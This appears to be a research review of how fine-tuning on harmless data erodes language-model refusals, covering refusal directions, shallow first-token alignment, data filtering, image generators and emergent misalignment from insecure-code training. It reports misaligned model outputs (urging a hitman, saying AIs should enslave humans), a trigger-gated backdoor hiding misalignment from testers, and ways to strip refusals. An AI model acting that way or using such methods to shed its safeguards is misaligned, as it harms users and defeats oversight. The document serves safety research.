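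Training fewer parameters did not protect Llama-2. After one epoch of Alpaca, the harmfulness rate was 25.2% with LoRA, and 24.8% and 26.4% with two other lightweight methods. Full fine-tuning gave a lower rate of 16.1%, but most of that gap probably comes from the settings, because full fine-tuning gave 23.6% when it used batches of 16, as the lightweight runs did.

### Loose scoring and the choice of requests

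A judge that labeled answers harmful too readily could also have inflated the results, but the harmfulness rate counts only scores of 5, which the judge was supposed to give only when a model fully carried out the prohibited request. With the scale reduced to harmful or not harmful, using a cutoff of 3, the judge agreed fairly well with human raters (Cohen's kappa of 0.79).

Other scoring methods also showed increases, but of very different sizes. For GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on Alpaca, a keyword search for refusals showed a rise from 11.2% to 44.6%. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged no answers before training and 1.8% afterwards, and two other moderation tools flagged less than 1%. These tools mainly detect toxic or explicit language, so they tend to miss a politely worded guide to writing malware.

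The measured loss of safety also depended heavily on the test requests. Qi and colleagues repeated the Alpaca comparison on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, using keyword scoring. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers rose from 0.8% to 20.2%, but Llama-2's rose only from 0% to 5.2%, about a third of its rate on the researchers' own requests. Keyword scoring had overcounted harmful answers in the GPT-3.5 Turbo test, so the low figure for Llama-2 probably reflects the requests more than the scoring.

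### Newer models and other kinds of data

Later experiments confirm that benign data can weaken refusals, but the size of the effect varies. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) repeats the Dolly experiment on three newer models. After one epoch, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.300 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 0.204 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 0.224. All three scores were substantially higher than before training, so newer and larger models were also affected. But the learning rate was $5 \times 10^{-4}$, five times the rate Qi and colleagues used for LoRA, and their results suggest that a high rate makes the damage worse.

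Task-specific data can also weaken refusals. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), attack success rates rose for Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B after training on school mathematics problems, sentences labelled by sentiment, or code. They rose further when the training data also included harmful examples. Yet Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that mathematics training reduced the share of one model's answers that a classifier flagged. The subject of the data is evidently a poor predictor of its effect on a particular model.

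After benign fine-tuning, the models tested in *DataShield* (2026) could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but were more inclined to comply with the harmful ones. The two kinds of prompt were clearly separate in the models' internal activations both before and after fine-tuning.

Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on data that a specialist firm might choose: 500 legal examples, 476 on cybersecurity or 1,131 on electrical engineering. For comparison, they trained it on Alpaca and on two harmful datasets of nearly 5,000 examples each. They tested each model with three automated attacks, which search for wording that gets a harmful request past a model's refusals.

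| Training data | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 18.8% |
| Electrical engineering | 20.0% |
| Alpaca | 20.4% |
| Legal | 21.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 21.7% |
| First harmful dataset | 42.5% |
| Second harmful dataset | 61.7% |

Pandey and colleagues found only tiny differences between the specialist models and the original, though they describe the specialist models as more vulnerable. The success rates they report for individual attacks are all consistent with 80 requests per attack. If they used that many, the attacks succeeded 45 times out of 240 on the original model and 52 times on the legal one, a difference that could easily be chance.

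Their training was fairly gentle, which may be why so little changed. They stopped each run once the loss fell to 1.3, and the models' scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests barely moved. But the harmful datasets still did serious damage under the same stopping rule. Their safety tests also measured resistance to attack, whereas Qi and colleagues put their requests to the models directly.

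Wang and colleagues found even less effect from ordinary data. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 1,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca. A language model then scored their answers to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). After 300 updates, the three models averaged between 1.00 and 1.13 on AdvBench, close to where they started. Explicitly harmful data produced averages between 4.59 and 4.74.

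The average score can be low even if a few answers are bad. An average of 1.13 could mean that about 3% of the answers scored 5 and the rest scored 1. But Llama-2's average rose much more in the original Alpaca experiment, from 1.05 to 1.79, although that experiment used different requests.

Better safety training in newer models might explain some of this difference. Wang and colleagues also tried "obedient agent" data like the data Qi and colleagues used to break GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, and the newer models averaged no more than 1.26 on AdvBench. The comparison is imperfect because Qi and colleagues addressed the model as the obedient agent in every test request, which probably made their attack more effective.

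The model's age can't be the whole explanation, though, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct appears in three of these studies with three different results. It became substantially more harmful after training on Dolly at a high learning rate and slightly more vulnerable in the experiments by Pandey and colleagues, but hardly changed in those by Wang and colleagues. The studies used different data and tests, so they don't isolate a cause. But the training settings are a likely cause, because Pandey and colleagues used a learning rate only a tenth of that in the Dolly experiment.

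### Image generators

Benign fine-tuning can also undo safety measures in models that generate images. Developers use various methods to stop these models from producing unwanted content such as nudity or violence. Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, applied 11 such methods to the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.5, then fine-tuned each version on about 5,000 captioned photographs of everyday scenes. They call a developer who weakens a model in this way an "unintentional attacker". They measured the damage as drift, the harmfulness after fine-tuning minus the harmfulness before:

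$$\Delta_h = h\big(\mathrm{BFT}_{\mathcal{D}}(\mathcal{S}(\mathcal{M})),\, \mathcal{H}\big) - h\big(\mathcal{S}(\mathcal{M}),\, \mathcal{H}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the original generator, $\mathcal{S}(\mathcal{M})$ is the version with a safety method applied, and $\mathrm{BFT}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is benign fine-tuning on the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The function $h$ gives a harmfulness score for the images that a model produces from a set of harmful prompts $\mathcal{H}$, based on two automatic image classifiers. Alam and colleagues convert the drift into a robustness score between 0 and 1:

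$$R = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\Delta_h}}$$

If harmfulness doesn't change, $\Delta_h$ is 0 and $R$ is 0.5. $R$ is lower if the model became more harmful and higher if it became less harmful. For example, if $h$ rises from 10 to 11, $R$ is about 0.27.

By this formula, only four of the 11 versions became more harmful after training on the everyday photographs. The worst two scored 0.149 and 0.159. Six versions averaged below 0.5 when the captions were in Arabic, Spanish, French or Hindi, but only two did when the training images were artistic or medical. A method called ESD scored 0.684 with the everyday photographs but 0.291 with the foreign-language captions, so a developer could not have predicted one result from the other.

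Alam and colleagues say that ESD and another method, SPM, lost some safety in the test with everyday photographs, but both scored 0.684, which by their formula means that harmfulness fell. Another method, SalUn, had an initial safety score equivalent to a harmfulness of 0.2 out of 100, yet its robustness score implies that harmfulness then fell by about one point, so the two figures can't describe the same prompts on the same scale. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing methods than for judging how much safety any of them lost.

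Training settings also affected robustness, which fell steadily for a sample of methods as the learning rate rose from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$. LoRA protected many of the safety methods better than full fine-tuning did, but the result depended on the size of its added matrices, known as the rank. As the rank rose from 4 to 16, SPM's score on Stable Diffusion v1.5 fell from 0.742 to 0.398, meaning the model became less safe by the formula.

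The choice of test prompts had an even larger effect. After training on the everyday photographs, ESD scored 0.684 on the main set of harmful prompts but only 0.020 on a set that researchers designed to get past safety measures. Image quality improved for all 11 methods, so a developer who checked only image quality would have thought the fine-tuning had gone well.

### Harmful examples in "benign" datasets

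Some datasets that researchers call benign may contain harmful examples. Wang and colleagues ran the safety classifier Llama Guard on their training data, and it flagged 0.6% of the examples from the cleaned version of Alpaca and 5% of the obedient agent data. At the 0.6% rate, it would flag about 300 of the roughly 50,000 Alpaca examples that Qi and colleagues used. Qi and colleagues also showed that ten harmful examples can break a model's safety training when it trains on nothing else, so 300 might do some damage even among thousands of harmless ones.

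This estimate is rough because the two groups used different versions of Alpaca and Llama Guard makes mistakes. Qi and colleagues had also removed examples containing sensitive phrases, 1,902 from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly, to imitate a developer who takes no safety precautions. This could have removed harmful requests as well as refusals.

The removal could also have increased the damage. The full Alpaca dataset includes those 1,902 examples, nearly 4% of the total, and any refusals among them might have helped preserve the model's safeguards. In the same paper, mixing in safety examples reduced the harm from Alpaca. The reported rates apply to datasets with most of their safety-related content removed.

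Contamination is an unlikely explanation for the mathematics result in *Unforgotten Safety*, since school problems contain little that a safety classifier would flag. Results from Wang and colleagues also count against contamination. Their cleaned Alpaca sample, in which 0.6% of examples were flagged, had almost no effect on safety. They also tested 100 Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had selected for their resemblance to harmful data in a model's internal calculations. Llama Guard flagged none of these, but they did more damage. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 2.24 on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, after training on them, compared with 1.69 after training on the ordinary sample.

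Wang and colleagues then built a dataset by rewording harmless requests to make the model more likely to refuse them and pairing each with its original helpful answer. They used a second classifier to discard any pair with a harmful request or answer, and Llama Guard flagged none of the rest. Training on this data raised the three models' average scores on AdvBench to between 2.08 and 2.82.

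## Which harmless examples do the damage, and how

Wang and colleagues found that 100 Alpaca examples did more damage than an ordinary sample, although a safety classifier flagged none of them. They chose those examples with a method from *What is in Your Safe Data?*, in which He, Xia and Henderson (2024) asked whether a small part of a harmless dataset causes most of the damage. He, Xia and Henderson compared each harmless example with a few harmful ones in two ways. One used activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. The other used gradients, which show how training on an example would change the model.

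### Gradient similarity

The gradient of a model's loss on an example lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if the weight increased, and training moves each weight a small step the other way. All examples share the same weights, so a step taken for one example also changes the loss on others. For a single small step, He and colleagues estimate the effect as

$$\ell(z';\theta) - \ell(z';\theta') \approx \eta \,\langle \nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta),\ \nabla_\theta \ell(z';\theta) \rangle$$

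Here $z$ is the harmless training example, $z'$ is the harmful one, $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights before and after the step, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The angle brackets denote a dot product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results.

Suppose a model has only two weights, its learning rate is 0.1, and the gradient of its loss on a harmful answer is $(2, -1)$. A harmless recipe has gradient $(3, 1)$, so the dot product of the two is $2 \times 3 + (-1) \times 1 = 5$. One training step on the recipe then lowers the loss on the harmful answer by about 0.5, which makes that answer about 1.6 times as likely. A film review with gradient $(-1, 2)$ has a dot product of $-4$ with the harmful answer's gradient, so a step on the review makes the harmful answer about a third less likely.

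Similarity to harmful answers predicted damage poorly on its own. The lowest-ranked Alpaca examples did as much damage as the highest-ranked ones, and the lowest-ranked Dolly examples did far more than the highest-ranked (47.9% harmful compliance against 4.9%). He and colleagues suspected that the score missed other factors. Compliance may depend on how much training helps the harmful answer relative to the refusal. If the gradient on a refusal were $(3, 0)$, the recipe would lower the refusal's loss by 0.9, helping the refusal more than the harmful answer. The ranking worked much better once the researchers also accounted for similarity to refusals.

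They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on different sets of examples and gave each resulting model the 520 AdvBench requests. A GPT-3.5 judge scored the answers, and only a score of 5 out of 5 counted as harmful.

| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 most similar to harmful data, by activations | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| 100 highest-ranked, by gradients | 66.5% | 53.3% |
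| 100 lowest-ranked, by gradients | 3.8% | 17.5% |
| Whole dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

The original model gave no harmful answers by this measure. After training on 100 openly harmful examples, it gave them 65.8% of the time, slightly less often than after training on the Alpaca examples with the most similar activations. The selected examples also increased harmful compliance in other models more than random examples did. The rate for Llama-3-8B was 57.0% with the activation-selected set and 25.9% with a random one. For Gemma-7B, the rates were 49.3% and 34.2%.

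### Lists, mathematics and long answers

The top Alpaca examples ranked by activations all had answers written as lists or bullet points. Lists also ranked highly by gradients, as did arithmetic and unit conversions. To check whether format mattered, He and colleagues trained Llama-2 on 100 random list examples from Alpaca and, separately, on 100 random mathematics examples. Harmful compliance was 39.4% after training on the lists and 56.3% after training on the mathematics.

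They also rewrote the answers in 100 random examples as lists, and harmful compliance rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. This is their best evidence on format, because the requests stayed the same and the answers were still harmless. The result also matters for ordinary customers, since support transcripts often contain numbered steps.

The gradient score predicts damage only roughly. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average similarity to harmful data was 0.05 for lists, 0.01 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and about −0.04 for random examples. Lists scored higher than GSM8K, yet the two did about equal damage (39.4% and 41.0%). The formula describes one small step from the starting weights, whereas real training takes many steps.

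Answer length may also distort these scores. Unadjusted gradients favoured short answers in work by He and colleagues, who corrected for this. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) proposes instead that the damage comes from outliers, harmless examples unlike the safe data a model already handles well. It reports a length bias in an existing method for finding them. Pandey and colleagues found that datasets with longer answers led to more successful attacks, with a rank correlation of 0.71. But they had only six datasets, and the two harmful ones had long answers, averaging 123 and 374 tokens compared with 56 for Alpaca. The correlation therefore can't separate the effect of length from that of harmful content.

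*When Safety Routing Breaks* tests whether the damage depends on examples whose gradients conflict with safety. Conflict made the damage worse but wasn't necessary for it. Models trained on the 100 least conflicting examples still had attack success rates above 52%, whichever alignment method the researchers had used beforehand. The paper attributes this to generic drift, the change in a model's weights that comes with any fine-tuning.

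That result is hard to reconcile with the 3.8% that He and colleagues got from their lowest-ranked Alpaca examples. The choice of test requests may explain part of the gap. *When Safety Routing Breaks* reports results on the 330 requests from the 2023 experiments, where Llama-2 did worse on them than on AdvBench. The two papers also ranked the examples differently.

### Refusal in the first few tokens

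Chat models begin most of their refusals in a few standard ways. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They argued that safety training changes little in an answer beyond these opening words.

The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is a product of two factors:

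$$\pi_\theta(h \mid x) = \pi_\theta(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi_\theta(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

The first factor is the probability of the opening token $h_1$, and the second is the probability of everything after it. Suppose that before safety training the factors are 0.5 and 0.2, so the harmful answer has a probability of 0.1. Safety training could cut this to 0.0002 by lowering only the first factor, to 0.001. If later training restored the first factor, the answer's probability would return to 0.1.

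Qi and colleagues found that a Llama-2 model without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests, but only 2.1% when they made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". When they started the safety-trained model's answer with the first five tokens of a harmful one, it went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time. The two models' predictions at each position in a harmful answer differed most over the first few tokens.

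Ordinary safety training gives a model little reason to learn to refuse partway through an answer. People who write example answers don't usually start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal rarely begins a harmful answer, so training rarely penalizes it for continuing one.

Harmless data may do damage because of how its answers begin. Chat models learn to begin ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while many fine-tuning datasets go straight to the answer. The model therefore gives the first token a low probability, and less probable tokens cause larger updates. The gradient for the correct token's output score has size $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token. If $p$ is 0.01 for the first token and 0.95 for a later one, the first token's gradient is about 20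 times as large. Qi and colleagues suggest that these large updates also disturb the refusals that would begin at the same position.

When Llama-2 was fine-tuned on Samsum, a set of dialogue summaries, harmful compliance rose from 1.5% to 22.1% after only 10 updates. With a dataset for turning questions into database queries, it rose from 1.5% to 13.6% over the same number of updates. After more than 600 updates, the rates were 25.5% and 14.9%, so most of the increase came in the first 10.

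Next, they tried a training method that limits how far the model's predictions can change, with a much tighter limit on the first five tokens. They combined it with warmup, which means raising the learning rate gradually over the first 10 updates. Testing each change separately gave these rates of harmful compliance for Llama-2:

| Training method | Dialogue summaries | Database queries |
|---|---|---|
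| Standard | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Standard with warmup | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| Limits, no warmup | 23.1% | 2.0% |
| Limits with warmup | 3.2% | 3.2% |

Warmup alone removed nearly all the damage from harmless data, while the limits alone worked on the database queries but not on the dialogue summaries. Qi and colleagues emphasised the limits because warmup did not help with openly harmful data, where the standard method gave about 89% with or without it. For harmless data, though, the experiment is stronger evidence that large early updates do the damage than that the first few tokens are responsible. Both explanations could hold if surprising first tokens cause the large updates.

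Later papers support the idea that ordinary safety training is shallow. Between tokens 20 and 100, the staged training method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) reports that refusals survive fine-tuning better if training keeps the model's confidence steady on a small set of safety-related tokens.

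A model's refusals mostly depend on the opening of its answer, but the model can detect harm well beyond that point. In an experiment in *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. The further into the answer they inserted them, the more clearly the model's activations at those tokens separated harmful from harmless text.

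### A direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in a model's activations. At each layer, a network represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in space. A direction in this space can track a property of the text, such as its topic or tone. The researchers averaged the activations for harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted:

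$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

They did this at every layer, for the tokens between the end of the request and the start of the answer, and kept the direction that gave the best control over refusals. In 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, erasing this direction from the activations largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma, for example, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga, saying yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

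Later research complicates this picture. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that many directions can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals because a request is unsafe, too vague or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, although the directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to the rest. Steering a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and refusing more harmless ones.

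*RefusalGuard* (2026) tracks what fine-tuning does to the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues did not study. During training on ten harmful examples, harmful requests activated the refusal directions less and less strongly, and the directions themselves moved. This supports the idea that fine-tuning damages refusal inside the network, but harmless data might have a different effect.

### How training on harmless answers could weaken both

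The token and direction accounts fit together because the refusal direction appears just before the model writes its first token. Training a model only to answer, never to refuse, could weaken refusals in the following way:

1. A training example begins with a direct answer where the model expected a stock phrase. The loss on the first token is high, so the update is large.
2. The update makes direct answers more likely at the start of a reply, which is also where a refusal would begin.
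3. With no refusals among the target answers, weakening the refusal signal incurs no penalty. It may even lower the loss on any request that the model was slightly inclined to refuse.
4. When a harmful request arrives, the model still registers the harm, but it now has a weaker refusal signal and a stronger tendency to answer.
5. Once the model has written the first few tokens of an answer, safety training does little to stop the rest.

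A small change in the scores at the fourth step can have a large effect. If a model chose only between a refusal with score $r$ and an answer with score $a$, the probability of refusing would be

$$p(\text{refuse}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r-a)}}$$

With a refusal score of 4 and an answer score of 1, the model refuses 95% of the time. If training lowers the refusal score to 3 and raises the answer score to 3.5, it refuses 38% of the time.

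Different experiments support different steps. The evidence for the first and last steps comes mainly from experiments on Llama-2, and the evidence that refusal directions move comes mainly from models trained on harmful data. Experiments on models trained on harmless data directly support the fourth step.

### Examples that make a model more compliant

*DataShield* measures two directions in the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The first separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The second, the compliance direction, separates answers that comply with a harmful request from refusals of the same request. The two directions are nearly at right angles in the middle layers, so activations can shift along one without shifting much along the other. After harmless fine-tuning, the model's activations for harmful requests changed only slightly along the first direction but moved much further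 towards compliance.

DataShield estimates the risk of each training example by measuring how much further the example's answer lies along the compliance direction than the model's own answer. The aim is to remove the riskiest examples before training.

The ranking predicted well which examples would make the model less safe. On DirectHarm4, a set of harmful requests, the original Llama-3 gave unsafe answers 12.75% of the time. That rate rose to 37% after training on 1,000 random Dolly examples and to 91% after training on the 1,000 highest-risk ones, but fell to 2% after training on the 1,000 lowest-risk ones. The highest-risk examples tended to have long answers to open-ended questions or requests for ideas. The lowest-risk ones were mostly classification tasks and questions about a supplied passage.

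The 2% figure may overstate how safe the last model was. A model trained on short factual answers may give short, useless answers to harmful requests, much as the model that Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained on multiple-choice questions replied with single letters. A judge could mark such answers safe even if the model no longer tended to refuse.

Some of the high-risk Dolly examples were also not entirely harmless, including one that explained how to fake a fever to skip school. But harmful content can't explain the whole ranking. Llama-3 gave unsafe answers 82.5% of the time after training on the 1,000 Dolly examples that the safety classifier Llama Guard ranked most suspicious, and 66.75% of the time after training on the 1,000 it ranked least suspicious. Both results were much worse than those from a random sample.

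In a more realistic test, the researchers started with 10,000 examples and removed the riskiest fifth. The table shows the share of unsafe answers on DirectHarm4.

| Model | Training data | Original model | All examples | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Alpaca | 12.75% | 23.75% | 14.25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca | 11.00% | 61.75% | 32.50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alpaca | 9.50% | 61.75% | 26.75% |
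| Llama-3-8B | Dolly | 12.75% | 79.00% | 60.00% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dolly | 11.00% | 80.50% | 47.00% |

Filtering helped in every case, removing between 29% and 86% of the increase. DataShield also gives results for Qwen2.5 on Dolly. However, on all three sets of requests, the unfiltered Qwen2.5 figures match those for Llama-3 with a different filter, so a copying error is likely.

A filter that ranks examples well can still leave Llama-3 giving unsafe answers 60% of the time, which suggests that the damage comes from more than a few bad examples. DataShield describes the loss of safety as cumulative, with each example moving the model by a different amount. This would explain why damage remains after filtering.

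The same experiments show that warmup isn't a general remedy. The researchers raised the learning rate gradually over the first tenth of training, and the models still became much less safe. The peak rate was $10^{-4}$, five times the rate Qi and colleagues used for Llama-2, but the two aren't directly comparable because the researchers trained LoRA adapters, whereas Qi and colleagues trained all the weights.

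### Learning to stop refusing

Wang and colleagues propose that the effect of a training example depends on the change in behaviour it requires. A model trained on a helpful answer to a harmful request learns to answer something it would have refused. A harmless request can require the same change if the model wrongly refuses it at first. For example, if a model refuses to tell a programmer how to kill a process, training it on the correct answer might teach it only to answer this kind of question. It might also teach the model to refuse less in general, in which case it may answer harmful requests too.

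In a preliminary experiment, Wang and colleagues tested what decides between these outcomes. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless requests that it tended to refuse, paired with ordinary helpful answers. The same refusal-triggering wording appeared in two training sets, but it followed a predictable surface pattern in only one of them.

| Training requests | Refused before training | Harmful compliance after training |
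|---|---|---|
| Predictable pattern | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| No predictable pattern | 0.91 | 0.69 |

Before fine-tuning, the model refused the two sets at almost the same rate, and the target answers were the same. Wang and colleagues explain the difference as shortcut learning. With a predictable pattern, the model could learn to ignore the wording that had triggered the refusals and keep its general tendency to refuse, but without one it had to reduce that tendency.

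The damage was large only when the model refused often at first and the requests had no predictable pattern to serve as a shortcut. When the requests had no such pattern but the model initially refused only 33% of them, harmful compliance reached 0.11. Across all nine versions of the experiment, the initial refusal rate was almost unrelated to the later damage, with a rank correlation of 0.10.

Wang and colleagues ran each version only once, but a gap of 64 points is too large to be explained by the kind of random variation that Fraser and colleagues saw. The scoring is a bigger concern, because it counts any answer without a refusal phrase as harmful. Elsewhere in the paper, the same measure reached 0.94 for a model whose answers averaged only 2.47 out of 5 for harmfulness. The 0.69 shows that the model had largely stopped refusing, but many of its answers may have been vague or useless.

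A second experiment used a language model to judge harm. Wang and colleagues made four datasets with the same target answers, but the model was more likely to refuse the requests in each successive dataset.

| Refused before training | Average harmfulness after training (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| 6% | 1.07 |
| 18% | 1.62 |
| 49% | 1.72 |
| 88% | 2.03 |

Training on the original requests with the same answers gave a score of 1.00, so the answers can't be the cause. The damage grew with the amount of refusal the model had to unlearn. This experiment also used a single run per dataset, so the small step from 1.62 to 1.72 is weak evidence of a real difference.

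Training on the refused requests changed the weights in broadly the same way as training on the original versions. Where the two sets of changes differed most, those from the refused requests were slightly more similar to the changes from harmful data. Their similarity was 0.13 for one harmful dataset and 0.23 for another, compared with 0.04 and 0.20 for the original requests. These gaps are too small to show that training on the refused requests works in the same way as training on harmful data.

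### Which explanations compete

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) divides the explanations into those about the model and those about the data. Explanations of different kinds are usually compatible. The refusal direction describes a model's state just before it answers, and the first-token account describes what it then writes. DataShield connects the two, since its high-risk examples moved activations towards compliance and also changed the model's predictions most over the first few tokens. Gradient similarity is a way to predict which examples will cause such a change, so it could be useful whatever the internal mechanism is.

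*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* reports that disabling between 0.0005% and 0.001% of a model's weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, sharply reduced its ability to write harmful answers. The model could still recognise harmful requests, refuse them and explain the risks. Recognising harm, refusing and writing a harmful answer therefore seem to be at least partly separate abilities. Harmless fine-tuning appears to weaken refusal, which would leave the model still able to recognise harmful requests and to write harmful answers.

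Generic drift and harm from particular examples are competing explanations. If any fine-tuning weakens refusals, choosing safer examples should help only a little. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* describes a related idea, elasticity, in which a model moves back towards its pretrained behaviour because pretraining used so much more data. The 52% attack success rate after training on the least conflicting examples supports this kind of explanation. But neither easily explains why training on 1,000 low-risk examples left Llama-3 with fewer unsafe answers than it started with, unless terse answers account for the result. Most instruction data may make a model more compliant, some examples much more than others, while a few may make it less compliant.

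*The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) proposes a different mechanism. Some attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens, carry information related to both refusals and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Fine-tuning improves accuracy by suppressing these heads, which also weakens refusals. This could be one way that compliance increases, but it would most naturally predict damage from data that trains factual accuracy. DataShield instead found that requests for ideas were among the riskiest examples and questions about a supplied passage among the safest.

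Wang and colleagues' account is compatible with the first-token and direction accounts, but it probably explains only part of the damage from ordinary datasets. Llama-3.1 refused only about 3% of a sample of ordinary Alpaca requests and 2% of the 100 examples that He and colleagues' method selected. Few of these examples required the model to give up a refusal, although training could still have reduced a tendency to refuse that was too weak to show. Wang and colleagues' account applies more directly to a hospital or security company whose harmless questions often sound dangerous. Such an organization might fine-tune a model because the model refuses too many of these questions.

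## Insecure code and broadly misaligned answers, from 2025

Flawed data can cause emergent misalignment, a different kind of damage from lost refusals. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) first reported it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, released as a preprint in February 2025 and published in *Nature* in January 2026. According to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, experts in a preregistered survey failed to predict the effect.

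### The insecure-code experiment

Each of the 6,000 training examples paired a request for code with an insecure answer. In one example, a user asks for a function that copies a file. The answer copies the file but also changes the permissions so that anyone with an account on the computer can read, alter or run the copy. The answers contain only code, with no comments or warnings. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk about the work, Evans describes the user as a novice who makes a very simple request and might use the bad code.

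Betley and colleagues adapted the requests from earlier research and removed anything that might give the flaws away. In their replies to referees, which *Nature* published under the title *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, they say they searched for security terms, deleted every comment and inspected the variable names. The words "kill" and "exploit" never appear in the data, and "payload" appears five times, in ordinary function calls. OpenAI's screening of fine-tuning files did not flag the dataset as malicious.

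After training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new coding requests, as expected. But it also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time when asked eight questions unrelated to coding, while the original GPT-4o gave none. When a user said they had had enough of their husband, the model suggested in one answer that they hire a hitman. When asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, it wrote that AIs should enslave humans.

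The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the model. GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, gave them about half the time, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini rarely did. The same model could also answer a question normally one time and maliciously the next.

In another version of the experiment, the model learned to write insecure code only when the request contained a trigger, such as a particular word. Its misaligned answers to other questions also appeared only with the trigger, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have missed them.

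Betley and colleagues also tested an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, every 10 updates during training. They sampled full answers and measured the probability of single words that would reveal misalignment. For example, they gave the model the complaint about the husband and a reply that began "You could consider hiring a", then recorded the probability that the next word was "hitman". Models trained on insecure code and on secure code changed in similar ways for about 40 updates. After that, the probability of misaligned choices kept rising in the insecure-code models but levelled off or fell in the others.

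### Scoring the answers

The eight questions are open-ended. One asks what the model would do as ruler of the world, and another how to make a quick buck. GPT-4o graded every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and, separately, for coherence. The researchers read off the probability $p(n)$ that the judge assigned to each score $n$ and took the weighted average:

$$s = \frac{\sum_{n=0}^{100} n\,p(n)}{\sum_{n=0}^{100} p(n)}$$

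If the judge gave a probability of 0.7 to a score of 10 and 0.3 to a score of 60, the answer would score 25. The researchers discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment.

The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* prints the judge's instructions. They begin with the researcher's worry that the model might be harmful, and they tell the judge to give a number when unsure so that no harmful case is missed. This wording could inflate the count, although the low cutoff of 30 lowers it.

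Betley and colleagues already had the eight questions when they built their datasets, so the result might have been specific to those questions. They therefore preregistered 48 more. Misaligned answers were less common on the new questions but still appeared.

### What the controls rule out

To test whether training on thousands of pieces of code could damage the models even if the code was secure, Betley and colleagues trained other models on secure code. These models gave essentially no misaligned answers. However, Domingues and colleagues found that the secure and insecure datasets, which Betley and colleagues call parallel, share fewer than 5% of their prompts, so differences between the prompts could have contributed to the result.

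The security-course control avoids this weakness because Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code and changed only the requests. Broad misalignment almost disappeared, so the code and its vocabulary aren't enough to cause it. The researchers suspect that the assistant's apparent intent matters, but a referee suggested that the harmless requests might simply be a strong cue for normal behaviour.

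Evidence suggests that the insecure-code models' broad misalignment was not just a loss of refusals like that seen in the models trained on Alpaca and Dolly. The insecure-code models still refused most harmful requests, and comparison models trained to comply with such requests did not become broadly misaligned. Evans reports a similar contrast on standard tests of truthfulness and ethical conduct, where only the insecure-code model was significantly misaligned across many benchmarks.

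One of *Nature*'s referees found it unsurprising that narrow training could remove refusals in general, because Arditi and colleagues had already shown that a single direction controls refusal. Betley and colleagues replied that losing refusals makes a model useful to people with bad intentions, whereas their own models gave harmful answers that nobody had asked for.

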